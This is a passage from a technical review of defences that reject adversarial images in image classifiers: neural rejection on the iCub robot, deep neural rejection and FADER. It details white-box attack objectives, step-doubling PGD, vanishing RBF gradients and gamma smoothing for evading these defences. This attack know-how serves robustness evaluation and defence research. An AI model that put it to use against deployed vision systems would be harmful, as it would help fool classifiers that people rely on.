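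In addition to the perturbation budget, the attack has a box constraint, which sets a lower and upper limit for each colour value in the image, normally 0 and 255. Setting both limits to the original value keeps that colour value unchanged. If the attack can change only the pixels on a bottle's label, it produces a pattern that someone could print as a sticker.

Each step of the attack depends only on s_k and the highest of the other SVM scores, so the attacker applies the chain rule to the difference between the two. The competing class can change during the attack, for instance from sponge to cup if the cup score overtakes the sponge score. For classifiers without a usable gradient, such as decision trees, Melis and colleagues suggested attacking a smooth substitute.

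The attack takes steps of a fixed size and stops when Ω changes by less than a small amount, so it can stall where the RBF scores are nearly flat. The iCub study may therefore have somewhat overestimated robustness. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) later tried a range of step sizes to help the attack escape these regions, doubling the initial size ten times and keeping the best result.

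### The experiment and its results

Melis and colleagues compared three classifiers on the same deep features: a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, and an RBF SVM with a rejection threshold of zero. All three used the one-versus-all scheme. They chose the penalty C and the kernel width γ by cross-validation to maximize accuracy on clean images, not resistance to attack. Without an attack, the linear and RBF SVMs were about equally accurate, and the linear SVM's results almost matched those of Pasquale and colleagues.

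They used the first 100 images of each object, which gave 2,800 training images and as many test images for iCubWorld28. They also used a smaller set, iCubWorld7, with one object from each category and 700 images each for training and testing. The smaller set makes the attacks easier to interpret. In iCubWorld28, an error-generic attack succeeds if it makes the robot mistake one cup for another, which the robot often does even without an attack. In iCubWorld7, every wrong label is for a different kind of object.

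For each classifier, they plotted accuracy against the ℓ2 budget, from 0 to 250, with pixel values between 0 and 255. They averaged the error-specific results over several target classes. They published the accuracies as curves without a table, so readers can only estimate the exact values. The linear and RBF SVMs lost accuracy at about the same rate, so the RBF kernel gave little protection by itself. With rejection, accuracy fell more slowly in most tests.

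The attacker's function Ω does not include rejection. If the last two classifiers are the same trained SVMs with and without rejection, as the description suggests, the attack produced the same altered images for both. The gap between their curves is then the share of attacked images that ended in a blind spot, with a wrong label but no positive score.

Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the study, later described the benefit more cautiously in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning. They wrote that the rejection mechanism was effective only against small perturbations and caused some additional errors on clean images. Larger perturbations made an image's features indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like the target object. They also noted that people can barely see the changes even when their ℓ2 size exceeds 150 to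 200.

One worked example in the iCub study has legible values. An error-specific attack tried to make the system label a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup:

| Pixels the attacker could change | ℓ2 size of the change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| all | 100 | detergent |
| all | 250 | cup |
| all | 500 | cup |
| all, smallest successful change | 290.03 | cup |
| bottle's label only, smallest successful change | 2,225.88 | cup |

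A change of 250 already produced the label "cup", yet the smallest successful change is given as 290.03, and Melis and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy. A change of 290 spread evenly over the picture would alter each colour value by only about one level out of 255.

Confining the attack to the bottle's label made the required change almost eight times as large, and much easier to see. If the label covered a tenth of the picture, each colour value on it would have to change by roughly 20 to 30 levels. But people expect a bottle to have a printed label, so a conspicuous sticker may not alarm anyone. The change is also far larger than the largest budget on the accuracy curves, so those curves don't show how well rejection works against stickers.

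### Why accuracy first rises

With rejection, accuracy rose at first as the attack got stronger. Melis and colleagues thought that even slight changes had moved the test images into blind spots, where the system rejected them. As larger changes were allowed, the attack moved the features into another class and accuracy fell.

Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which stops counting rejections as errors once the budget exceeds zero. Any further rise would suggest that the attack was weaker than it could have been. Suppose that, of 100 clean images, the system labels 60 correctly, labels 25 wrongly and rejects 15. Its accuracy is 60% without an attack and 75% under an attack too weak to change any decision. If a slightly stronger attack pushes ten of the wrongly labelled images into a blind spot, where the system rejects them, the accuracy rises to 85%. An attacker who wanted wrong labels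 already had them for those ten images and should have left the images alone. A larger budget never forces the attacker to make a larger change, so under the best possible attack the accuracy can only stay level or fall once the budget is above zero.

This matters most for iCubWorld28, where the classifier probably mislabelled about a third of the images before any attack. Melis and colleagues did not plot the rejection rate separately, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from the scoring and how much from images moving into blind spots. Sotgiu and colleagues plotted it for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and found that it at first grew with the budget. This supports the blind-spot explanation, though the jump in scoring can also contribute to the rise.

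### What the stricter threshold gained and cost

Melis and colleagues then made the system reject more readily by tightening the thresholds until each SVM's false negative rate, estimated on a validation set, had risen by 5% (presumably percentage points). A false negative is an image of a class that doesn't get a positive score from that class's SVM.

They reported a significant improvement in security on iCubWorld7, the only dataset for which they plotted results with the stricter setting. The classifier now rejected inputs from more of the space between the classes, so the attacker had to bring an input's features closer to the wrong class's training data.

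The drawback was that the system failed on more clean images. If the cup SVM no longer gives a picture of a cup a positive score, the system either rejects the picture or gives it another label. Five extra false negatives per hundred images of each class therefore mean at most about five fewer correct labels per hundred. The loss can be smaller, because the system may already have mislabelled some of those five. This estimate ignores images whose highest-scoring class changes because the thresholds moved by different amounts.

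Melis and colleagues tried only two settings and did not report the whole system's false rejection rate at either. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the trade-off but not the best threshold.

### Blind-spot and indistinguishable examples

Melis and colleagues attributed blind-spot examples to the classifier, because it gives a known label to a region where it had no training data. A better classifier on the same features can correct that. They attributed indistinguishable examples to the features. If the network maps an altered detergent bottle to the same region of feature space as real cups, a classifier that receives only those features cannot tell them apart.

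Blind spots arise because ordinary training does not teach a classifier to leave regions without training images unlabelled. Biggio and Roli pointed out that the classifier can assign such a region to any class without substantially increasing its training loss. This does little harm when new inputs resemble the training data, as most learning methods assume, but an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. The attacker also has a lot of empty space to use, especially when the features have thousands of dimensions or wide gaps separate the classes.

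A search for the smallest change that flips a label tends to produce blind-spot examples, because it stops just inside the wrong class's region, at a point that may still be far from that class's training images. Melis and colleagues instead maximized the wrong class's lead within a limit on the size of the change. With an RBF SVM, this moves the image's features towards that class's training data.

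The two kinds are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. A point at a moderate distance from the cups may be rejected under one threshold and accepted under another. Melis and colleagues did not measure how far their successful examples lay from the nearest training images. Their explanation that the features drift into another class fits the curves, but an image can get a positive score without being indistinguishable from the training data. Some of the attacks that got past the threshold might have failed against a better classifier on the same features.

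### How far the features move

To find out why small changes to an image have such large effects, Melis and colleagues changed each training image by an ℓ2 distance of exactly 10, once with random noise and once with adversarial noise in the attack's direction. They then measured how far the network's 4,096 features moved. Random noise moved them by 0.022 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Adversarial noise moved them about 108 times as far, by 2.386 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.386.

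A change of 10, spread evenly over an image of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, alters each value by less than a twentieth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it could not record this change. The measurement therefore describes how the network responds to very small changes, rather than an attack that someone could carry out with a saved picture.

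Melis and colleagues concluded that the network violates the smoothness assumption of learning algorithms, that nearby inputs should have similar representations. The contrast with random noise is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Each image has 49,152 colour values, so a random change is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, and typically only about 1/222 of it lies along that direction. If the features responded to only one direction, random noise would move them about 222 times less than noise along that direction, even if the network were a perfectly smooth linear function. One would expect a ratio of 108 if a few directions have most of the effect.

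The ratio does show that a test with random noise provides almost no evidence about security. For the defence, it matters more whether 2.386 is a large distance in feature space, and the study gives no typical distance between classes for comparison. The kernel offers a rough scale. At γ = 0.01, the largest value that Melis and colleagues tried, a support vector's influence falls to 37% at a distance of 10, and a shift of 2.386 covers about a quarter of that distance. If the features kept moving at the same rate, a pixel change of about 42 would cover the full distance, well within the budgets tested. At γ = 0.0001, the pixel change needed would be about 420. The study does not report which value of γ cross-validation selected.

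Melis and colleagues also inferred that images lie very close to the decision boundary in the adversarial direction. They are close relative to the size of change a person would notice, but the detergent bottle kept its label after a change of 100, ten times the size used in this measurement.

### What a new classifier cannot repair

Melis and colleagues concluded from these results that even a well-designed replacement for the last layer can only mitigate the problem, because it has no control over the features the network computes from an altered image. Biggio and Roli reached the same conclusion and wrote that a lasting fix requires retraining or redesigning the deeper layers.

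Melis and colleagues suggested training the network so that small changes to an image cause only small changes in its features. One existing method does this by penalising the network when two nearly identical images have very different features, though its developers had tested it only on small image distortions. Melis and colleagues also suggested enforcing a minimum margin around training images, or changing the network's activation functions and the regulariser, the part of the training objective that discourages overly complex solutions. They did not test any of these suggestions.

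Such repairs partly conflict with the reason for choosing neural rejection, which was that retraining the network is impractical for the robot. A manufacturer could train a more stable network once, on large computers, and install it with its weights fixed. The robot would still learn new objects by updating the classifier alone. An existing robot whose network nobody can replace would have only the limited protection that rejection gives.

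It is also uncertain how much protection such a robot needs. Melis and colleagues did not build a physical adversarial object, but they cited work by others in which adversarial images remained adversarial after being printed and photographed, and in which specially made glasses fooled face recognition. Demontis argued that attackers of computer-vision systems were, at the time, very unlikely to have a clear financial motive, unlike criminals trying to evade malware detectors.

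Melis and colleagues also warned that a malicious teacher could spoil what a robot learns from people by supplying a few wrong labels, an attack known as data poisoning. Rejection does not prevent this, and the robot may ask the teacher to label any image it rejects. Labelling an adversarial image correctly could help, because it adds a training point in a region that had none. If the teacher gives a wrong label instead, the robot would then accept similar images with that label.

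Sotgiu and colleagues later tried to improve the defence without retraining the network. They argued that the last layer alone was not enough, because even small changes to the input can make adversarial examples indistinguishable there, so they trained SVMs on several layers.

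## Deep neural rejection: SVMs on several layers

Deep neural rejection (DNR) keeps the RBF SVM and the threshold of neural rejection, but bases the decision on several hidden layers instead of one. Sotgiu and colleagues designed it for networks that are already trained, so a designer can add it to a network without changing it. Training DNR requires no adversarial examples. Most earlier detectors that used several layers did need these examples, which took computation to generate and required designers to guess which attack to imitate.

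### What an earlier layer can add

Successive layers of a network can enlarge a small adversarial change to the pixels until, at the last hidden layer, an altered picture of a 3 has the features of an 8. At an earlier layer, the same picture may still have features close to those of other 3s, because the change has passed through fewer layers. A classifier trained on the earlier layer would then label the picture a 3, while one trained on the last layer would label it an 8. Clean images should rarely produce such a disagreement. Alternatively, the early features might lie far from those of every class, and the earlier classifier would then give every class a low score.

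The order of the layers also makes the attack harder. In a simple chain of layers, an image with exactly the same early features as a real 8 would also have the same features at the last layer. The reverse isn't true, because layers discard information, so many different sets of early features can produce the same last-layer features. Any of these sets is enough to fool NR, but to fool a system that also checks an early layer, the attacker needs one that resembles the early features of an 8.

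This argument gives no estimate of how much harder the attack becomes. The attacker can compute gradients through early layers just as easily as through late ones, and the extra change to the image may still be too small for a person to see. An SVM trained on the earliest layer alone would probably make more mistakes on clean images, because images of the same class usually differ more from one another at that layer.

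### The architecture

The designer chooses a few layers and trains an RBF SVM on each one. Each of these base SVMs scores every class, so three layers and ten classes produce 30 scores per image. Another RBF SVM, the combiner, takes these scores as input and computes the final decision scores s_1 to s_c, where c is the number of classes.

Sotgiu and colleagues tested DNR on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They used three layers for each. Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, a doctoral thesis, gives the size of each layer and the SVM settings that cross-validation selected:

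| Data set | Input to the SVM | Numbers per image | C | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | second convolutional layer | 1,600 | 10 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | third convolutional layer | 576 | 10 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | last hidden layer | 32 | 1 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | combiner: scores of the three SVMs | 30 | 0.1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | third pooling layer | 4,096 | 10 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | last convolutional layer | 2,048 | 1 | 0.001 |
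| CIFAR-10 | last hidden layer | 512 | 1 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | combiner: scores of the three SVMs | 30 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The 2020 paper describes a different MNIST network, whose last two hidden layers have 200 units each. The SecML tutorial uses the layers and settings in the table and attributes the settings to the paper, so the thesis probably describes the network that Sotgiu and colleagues used.

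Deep neural rejection applies NR's rejection rule to the combiner's scores. Sotgiu and colleagues wrote the rule as an extra class, numbered 0, whose score s_0 is always θ. If class 0 has the highest score, the system rejects the input.

The combiner measures distance between sets of 30 scores, not between images or features. The table shows the effect of disagreement between the base SVMs in an idealised case, where each one gives a clean image a score of 1 for its own class and −1 for the other nine, and γ = 1, as in both experiments. It lists how far an altered 3 lies from the nearest clean set of scores, and how much influence a support vector at that nearest set still has.

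| Scores of the altered 3 | Squared distance to the nearest clean set | Influence, exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|
| one SVM's score for 3 falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| one SVM gives every class −1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| the last layer's SVM favours 8, the other two favour 3 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| all three SVMs give every class −1 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| all three SVMs favour 8 | 0 | 1 |

An image that fools only the last layer is still far from clean 3s and even farther from clean 8s, so the combiner's scores fall towards their biases and the system can reject it. In this example, the attack succeeds fully only when all three SVMs give the same wrong class the highest score. Real scores vary much more, and the combiner has to accept clean images despite this variation, so partial agreement may be enough in practice.

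For images far from all training data, each base SVM's scores approach its biases. The combiner therefore receives nearly the same 30 numbers for every such image, and it rejects either all of these images or none. A designer can check which by giving the combiner the 30 biases and comparing its highest score with θ.

The very small C of the CIFAR-10 combiner also limits the choice of threshold. If the combiner is one-versus-all and has about 1,000 training images per class, the images of a class can raise its score by at most 0.1 above its bias, because each adds at most C. A θ more than 0.1 above the largest bias would then reject every input, while a θ below the largest bias would accept inputs far from the combiner's training data. The usable range is therefore at most 0.1 wide, and a fixed threshold of zero, which suited the iCub robot, could easily fall outside it.

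### Training the combiner on held-out scores

The base SVMs' scores on their own training images are misleading data for training the combiner. When an RBF SVM scores one of its own support vectors, that image is at distance zero from itself, so it adds its full weight to its own class's score. With C = 10, this can add as much as 10. New images don't get this boost, so their scores tend to be less confident. A combiner trained on the inflated scores might therefore reject many ordinary images or give too much weight to an unreliable layer.

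Sotgiu and colleagues avoided this with stacked generalisation (Wolpert, 1992). They divided the 10,000 training images into three folds, trained the base SVMs on two and scored the images in the third, then repeated this until they had scored every fold. Each image received 30 scores from SVMs that had not been trained on it. They then trained the combiner on these scores and the images' true labels. Designers normally retrain the base classifiers on all the images afterwards, so the finished system's base SVMs are slightly better than those that produced the combiner's training scores.

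They also trained the network on other images, 30,000 for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. A network tends to separate the classes more cleanly on images it was trained on, so SVMs trained on the features of those images would have a similar problem with new images.

This training does not optimise for rejection. Cross-validation selected C and γ for accuracy on clean images, the base SVMs learned to label inputs rather than to recognise unfamiliar ones, and the rejection threshold θ was set afterwards. Sotgiu and colleagues suggested training the base SVMs and the combiner together as future work.

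### The defence-aware objective

As with NR, an attack on the network alone makes DNR look stronger than it is. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) used such attacks to compare eight detectors on four image data sets, and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. One of the eight was a version of DNR with a 10% false rejection rate.

Sotgiu and colleagues instead gave their attacker full knowledge of DNR. The attacker minimises this quantity within the perturbation budget:

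Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′), with j ranging over the real classes other than y

This is the gap from the iCub attack, but the scores now come from the combiner. The attacker computes the gradient by applying the chain rule through the combiner, then the three base SVMs, then the network down to the pixels.

The maximum excludes class 0. If class 0 were included, then whenever θ exceeded every wrong class's score, the attacker could reduce Ω only by lowering the true class's score. The image would move into the rejection region and stay there, while a negative Ω wrongly suggested progress. With class 0 excluded, each step also tends to raise the score of the leading wrong class. On a toy problem with three classes in two dimensions, Sotgiu and colleagues showed the attack passing over the rejection region and ending inside a wrong class.

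However, leaving out class 0 only removes a reward for being rejected; it does not penalize rejection. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that uses the same objective, describes Ω as "negative in case of successful evasion". That is correct, because a wrong class that wins must outscore the true class. But Ω can also be negative for a rejected image, as with the iCub attack. If s_y = −0.9, the best wrong score is −0.5 and θ = 0, the image is rejected even though Ω = −0.4.

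This can mislead even an attacker with a perfect search method. Suppose another image within the budget has s_y = −0.1 and a best wrong score of 0.2. The system accepts it with a wrong label, so the attacker should prefer it. But its Ω is −0.3, which is higher than the rejected image's, so an attack that minimises Ω chooses the rejected image. The loss that replaces s_y with the larger of s_y and θ ranks the two correctly, giving the rejected image 0.5 and the accepted one −0.2.

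The flaw matters most when it is easier to lower the true class's score than to raise another's. This is likely with an RBF SVM, because moving away from a class in almost any direction lowers its score, while raising another class's score requires moving towards that class's training data. Every such failure adds to DNR's measured robustness.

### Searching with doubled steps

The attacker minimises Ω by PGD with a variable step size. At each point, the attacker computes the gradient once and tries a short step along it, then doubles the step length ten times, trying each length. It projects each candidate back into the budget and moves to the one with the lowest Ω.

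Ten doublings make the longest step 1,024 times the first. A step that long lets the attacker jump across a dip where shorter steps would get stuck. It can also compensate for a gradient about a thousand times too small, but not for one that has practically vanished. Crecchi and colleagues reported that attacks on DNR often stalled in such flat parts of the rejection region.

The pseudocode in *FADER* and in the thesis differs from the description because it compares each candidate with the previous one instead of with the best so far. If four successive steps gave Ω values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.55, it would select the last candidate, because 0.55 is lower than 0.6, instead of the second. The software may well follow the description, but anyone who reimplements the attack from the pseudocode would get a weaker one.

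Sotgiu later compared this search with ordinary PGD, which takes steps of a fixed length. Ordinary PGD made DNR look much more robust than it was. On MNIST with a budget of 1.5, DNR had a robust accuracy of 100% under ordinary PGD and 71% under the search with doubled steps. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.2, the figures were 95% and 53%.

The new search was sometimes weaker than ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the undefended network to 38% and NR to 43%, while the search with doubled steps left them at 42% and 46%. A careful evaluator would run both attacks and count an image as safe only if it survived both.

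### The experiment and its results

Sotgiu and colleagues compared three systems on each data set: the undefended network, NR on its last hidden layer, and DNR. They ran the experiment five times, each time drawing 10,000 images to train the SVMs and 1,000 to test them, and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, the network had been trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 training images, which left exactly 10,000 for the SVMs. If every run used those same images, the spread between runs mainly reflects the choice of test images and is a poor measure of how much DNR depends on its training data.

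They set θ so that each defence rejected 10% of clean images, which makes the defences' robust accuracies comparable. They measured attack budgets in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and tested budgets up to 5 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10. As in the iCub study, they counted a rejection as an error on a clean image and as correct on an attacked one.

Without an attack, both defences did slightly worse than the undefended network because they rejected some clean images. Crecchi and colleagues give clean accuracies of 98.4% for NR and 96.1% for DNR on MNIST, and 91.5% and 91.3% on CIFAR-10. These figures presumably describe the classifiers without rejection, or only the images that the systems accepted, because a system that rejects 10% of clean images could score at most 90% if rejections counted as errors. On either reading, DNR's additional layers lowered clean accuracy by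 about two percentage points on MNIST and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

The 2020 paper presents robust accuracy as curves. Sotgiu later published values for one budget per data set and added ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives robust accuracy under the search with doubled steps. For comparison, its third column gives the calculated score of the undefended network if it rejected a random tenth of its inputs.

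| Data set and budget | Undefended network | Same, rejecting 10% at random | NR | DNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1.5 | 20% | 28% | 60% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | 42% | 48% | 46% | 53% |
| ImageNet10, ε = 1.0 | 23% | 31% | 41% | 55% |

DNR outperformed NR on all three data sets, by 11, 7 and 14 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large with 1,000 test images, or 500 for ImageNet10. A more serious concern is that the attack may not have been equally effective against both defences. The choice of search method changed DNR's result by 29 points on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10, far more than its lead over NR, so an even better search might have removed that lead.

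On CIFAR-10, NR did no better than random rejection against attacks at this budget. Rejecting a random tenth of all inputs turns a tenth of the network's errors into rejections, which raises its robust accuracy from 42% to 48%, above NR's 46%. DNR did five points better than random rejection. NR still has an advantage on clean images, because it is more likely to have mislabelled the ones it rejects.

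The CIFAR-10 budget is also very small. A change of 0.2 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values alters each by less than one brightness level out of 255. Even so, DNR gave 47% of the attacked images a wrong label. The MNIST budget of 1.5, spread the same way, is about 14 levels per pixel, which is easier to see but leaves the digit readable.

### More rejections, lower accuracy

As the budget grew, both defences at first rejected more of the attacked images and then missed more of them.

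On CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.1 to 1, and on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, NR tended to reject more images than DNR but had lower robust accuracy. This can happen because robust accuracy counts both the attacked images a system rejects and those it still labels correctly. Suppose NR rejects 25 of 100 attacked images and labels 20 correctly, while DNR rejects 18 and labels 35 correctly. NR's robust accuracy is then 45%, and DNR's is 53%.

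Correct labels accounted for much of DNR's result. The rejection rates that Sotgiu and colleagues plotted for CIFAR-10 stay below 30%, so at least 23 of the 53 points at a budget of 0.2 must come from images that DNR accepted and labelled correctly.

Sotgiu and colleagues attributed DNR's advantage to tighter boundaries around the training classes, which they thought resulted from the information in earlier layers. But tighter boundaries alone would normally lead to more rejections, and DNR had fewer. It would fit the counts better if the early layers helped DNR to classify altered images as well as detect them. When a small change has not yet altered the early features much, two of the three base SVMs may still score the true class high enough for the combiner to return it.

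When two systems have the same robust accuracy, the one that rejects less is more useful and is a less attractive target for an attacker who wants to force rejections.

### The price of a higher threshold

Sotgiu and colleagues chose a 10% false rejection rate, but they also varied θ to test other rates. For NR and DNR on both data sets, they plotted robust accuracy against the share of clean images rejected, with a separate curve for each budget from 0.5 to 2 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10. In all four cases, a higher θ caught more attacks and rejected more clean images.

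At one end of such a curve, θ is low enough that the system rejects nothing, and its robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels correctly. At the other end, θ exceeds every score and the system rejects everything, so every detector, however poor, reaches a robust accuracy of 100% with a false rejection rate of 100%.

A rising curve therefore does not by itself show that the threshold detects attacks, because random rejection also raises robust accuracy. If a system without rejection labels a share a of attacked images correctly, rejecting a random share r of all inputs raises its robust accuracy to a + r(1 − a), which is a straight line between the two ends of the curve. With a = 40%, random rejection gives a robust accuracy of 46% at a false rejection rate of 10%, 52% at 20% and 70% at 50%. The threshold detects attacks only to the extent that the measured curve lies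 above this line.

The steepness of the curve shows how much the share of attacks stopped rises relative to the share of clean images rejected when the threshold increases slightly. Suppose that raising θ rejects another 5% of clean images and stops another 10% of attacked ones. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the system rejects about 500 additional clean images for each additional attack it stops, so the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than 500 needless rejections. If half of all inputs were attacks, the system would reject one additional clean image for every two additional attacks it stopped.

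The curves probably make a strict threshold look better than it is. The attack objective Ω does not contain the threshold θ, so the attack produces the same altered images whatever the threshold, and the curves show only how a stricter system would treat those images. A real attacker facing a stricter system would aim for a higher score in the wrong class and give up some of the lead over the true class to get it. To measure that trade-off, an evaluator would have to add θ to the objective and repeat the attack for each threshold.

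Sotgiu and colleagues concluded that DNR outperformed defences that use only the last layer, even against an attacker who knew about DNR. They called their analysis "a promising way of defending against adversarial examples". Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues later overturned this claim in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), where they cut DNR's robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

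## FADER: fewer reference points and a smoother attack

An RBF SVM compares every input with all of its support vectors, which makes NR slow and DNR even slower. FADER (Fast Adversarial Example Rejection) replaces the SVMs with small RBF networks that need far fewer comparisons. Crecchi and colleagues also proposed a way to attack DNR in the flat regions where earlier attacks had stalled, which helps show how much of DNR's measured robustness was real.

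### The running cost of an RBF SVM

With n support vectors and m features, scoring one image takes roughly n × m subtractions and multiplications, and the system must store n × m numbers. Sotgiu points out that n grows in proportion to the size of the training set. A multiclass SVM tends to keep almost every training image, because the SVMs for different classes have different support vectors. DNR's combiner for CIFAR-10 kept all 10,000 of its training examples. The four SVMs in that system hold 25,555 support vectors, which take up 311 MB at 8 bytes per number.

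On Sotgiu's workstation, the undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 5,000 images in 1.2 seconds. NR took 2.6 seconds and DNR took 16.9. The network ran on a graphics card and the SVMs on an ordinary processor, so the gap would probably be narrower if both ran on the same hardware.

### Learned centres and widths

The designer of an SVM cannot directly set the number of support vectors, because it comes out of the training. An RBF network has a number of reference points, called centres or prototypes, that the designer fixes in advance. Its score for class k looks almost the same as the SVM's:

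s_k(z) = Σ w_ki exp(−γ_i‖z − r_i‖²) + b_k

The sum runs over the centres r_i, and w_ki is the weight of centre i for class k. In the SVM, every reference point is a training image and all share one γ. Training the RBF network adjusts the centres, widths, weights and biases together by gradient descent. A centre can therefore move to the middle of a cluster, where there may be no training image, and take on a γ_i that suits the cluster's size. One such centre can replace many support vectors. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, Crecchi and colleagues obtained similar accepted regions from an SVM with 34 support vectors and an RBF network with three centres.

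In the fast version of DNR, each of the three chosen layers has its own RBF network, and another RBF network is the combiner. The underlying deep network keeps its original weights.

As with an SVM, setting θ above the largest bias keeps the accepted region bounded, provided every γ_i is positive. A designer should check the biases, because an RBF network learns them differently from a one-versus-all SVM and they may not be negative. A few wide centres may also enclose more empty space than many narrow ones, which would let more blind-spot examples through.

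### Prototype counts and clean accuracy

Crecchi and colleagues compared the SVM and RBF-network versions on the same data and layers as the earlier DNR experiments. The table counts both support vectors and centres as prototypes, and the totals are recalculated from the counts for each part of the system. The accuracies are for unattacked images.

| System | Prototypes, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Prototypes, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
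|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | 736 | 98.4% | 5,257 | 91.5% |
| Fast NR | 10 | 98.5% | 100 | 91.1% |
| DNR | 14,567 | 96.1% | 25,555 | 91.3% |
| Fast DNR | 560 | 98.9% | 1,000 | 89.2% |

Some of the prototype totals in the 2020 preprint are wrong. It gives 11,527 for DNR on MNIST, which includes only the third convolutional layer and the combiner. For fast DNR on CIFAR-10 it gives 900 instead of 1,000, and for NR on CIFAR-10 it gives 5,257 in one column and 5,275 in another. With the corrected totals, FADER reduces DNR's prototypes about 26-fold on both data sets, whereas the preprint reports 20-fold on MNIST and 28-fold on CIFAR-10. The preprint's reductions for NR, 73-fold and about 50-fold, are correct.

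In the preprint's conclusion, Crecchi and colleagues also claim an 80-fold reduction on CIFAR-10, but the preprint's table does not support this. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, they report a 50-fold reduction on CIFAR-10 and an 82-fold reduction on ImageNet10, the set of larger photographs.

The prototype count overstates the saving for DNR, because prototypes differ in size. Replacing the combiner on CIFAR-10 removes 9,900 prototypes, but each has only 30 numbers, while a prototype at the earliest layer has 4,096. FADER reduces the total stored numbers for DNR on CIFAR-10 about 14-fold. In Sotgiu's timings for 5,000 images, the time DNR added to the network's own running time fell about fourfold, from 15.7 seconds to 3.7. For NR it fell from 1.36 seconds to 0.05. Fixed costs, such as moving large feature vectors from the graphics card to the processor, may explain why DNR gained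 less.

Crecchi and colleagues reported that the smaller systems were as accurate as the originals. That holds for NR, where the differences are at most 0.4 points, but Fast DNR lost 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and gained 2.8 on MNIST. The MNIST result helps to explain why DNR was less accurate than NR on that dataset. Fast DNR uses the same three layers as DNR and is slightly more accurate than NR there, so the earlier layers do not in themselves reduce accuracy. DNR's lower accuracy must have come from the SVMs it trained on those layers or from its combiner.

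### The fast versions under attack

In the white-box tests, all four defences lost accuracy more slowly than the undefended network as the budget grew. The table adds the fast versions to Sotgiu's comparison between the search with doubled steps and ordinary PGD with fixed steps. The budgets are the same as before (ε = 1.5 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10).

| System | MNIST, doubled steps | MNIST, fixed steps | CIFAR-10, doubled steps | CIFAR-10, fixed steps |
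|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | 60% | 82% | 46% | 43% |
| Fast NR | 59% | 84% | 46% | 40% |
| DNR | 71% | 100% | 53% | 95% |
| Fast DNR | 62% | 74% | 45% | 40% |

When the attack's steps were doubled, fast NR and NR scored within a point of each other. Fast DNR scored 9 points lower than DNR on MNIST and 8 points lower on CIFAR-10, which removed nearly all of DNR's lead over NR. The two versions of DNR tied only on ImageNet10, at 55%.

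On CIFAR-10, the attack with fixed steps was stronger against both fast versions, reducing each to 40% accuracy. The undefended network scored 38% under the same attack, and would have scored 44% if it had rejected a random tenth of its inputs. At this budget, neither fast version did better than random rejection.

Crecchi and colleagues also ran a black-box test with an attacker who did not know about the rejection rule. On MNIST, the accuracy and rejection rates of NR, fast NR and DNR rose at the largest budgets. The attack had pushed the features so far that they landed in empty space again, where the system rejects the image. This rise is not evidence of security, because the attacker could have stopped at a smaller change that worked.

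### Why the gradient vanishes

The contribution of a single support vector to a score is α·y·exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the input's features. Differentiating with respect to d gives −2αyγd·exp(−γd²), so the slope has the size

2αγd·exp(−γd²)

The slope is zero at the support vector, because the score has a peak or a trough there. It grows until d = 1/√(2γ) and then shrinks, because the exponential falls much faster than d grows. If every support vector in an SVM is at least a distance D away, where D > 1/√(2γ), the length of the gradient is at most 2γD·exp(−γD²) times the sum of the weights. That sum is fixed after training, so the gradient tends to zero as D grows.

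The table gives the slope from one support vector with α = 1.

| Distance d | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.00074 | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.00009 | 0.074 |
| 30 | about 10⁻³⁸⁹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.00007 |

A large γ makes the score steep close to the support vector and almost flat further away. At a given distance d, the slope is largest when γ = 1/d², so reducing γ helps an attacker whenever d exceeds 1/√γ. In single-precision arithmetic, the exponential rounds to exactly zero once γd² exceeds about 104, which for γ = 1 means a distance of just over 10. The gradient is then also zero, so taking longer steps doesn't help.

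DNR has this problem in both its combiner and its base SVMs, whose gradients the attacker multiplies together by the chain rule. If each gradient is a thousand times smaller than it would be near the training data, the product is a million times smaller, far more than the doubled steps can make up for.

### Gamma smoothing

Crecchi and colleagues address this with gamma smoothing, which computes the gradients on a copy of the classifier with a smaller γ. The copy's scores fall off more slowly with distance from each support vector, so the attacker still gets a usable gradient where the real score is flat. The copy only guides the search, and the attacker has to run an image through the real classifier to know whether it has succeeded.

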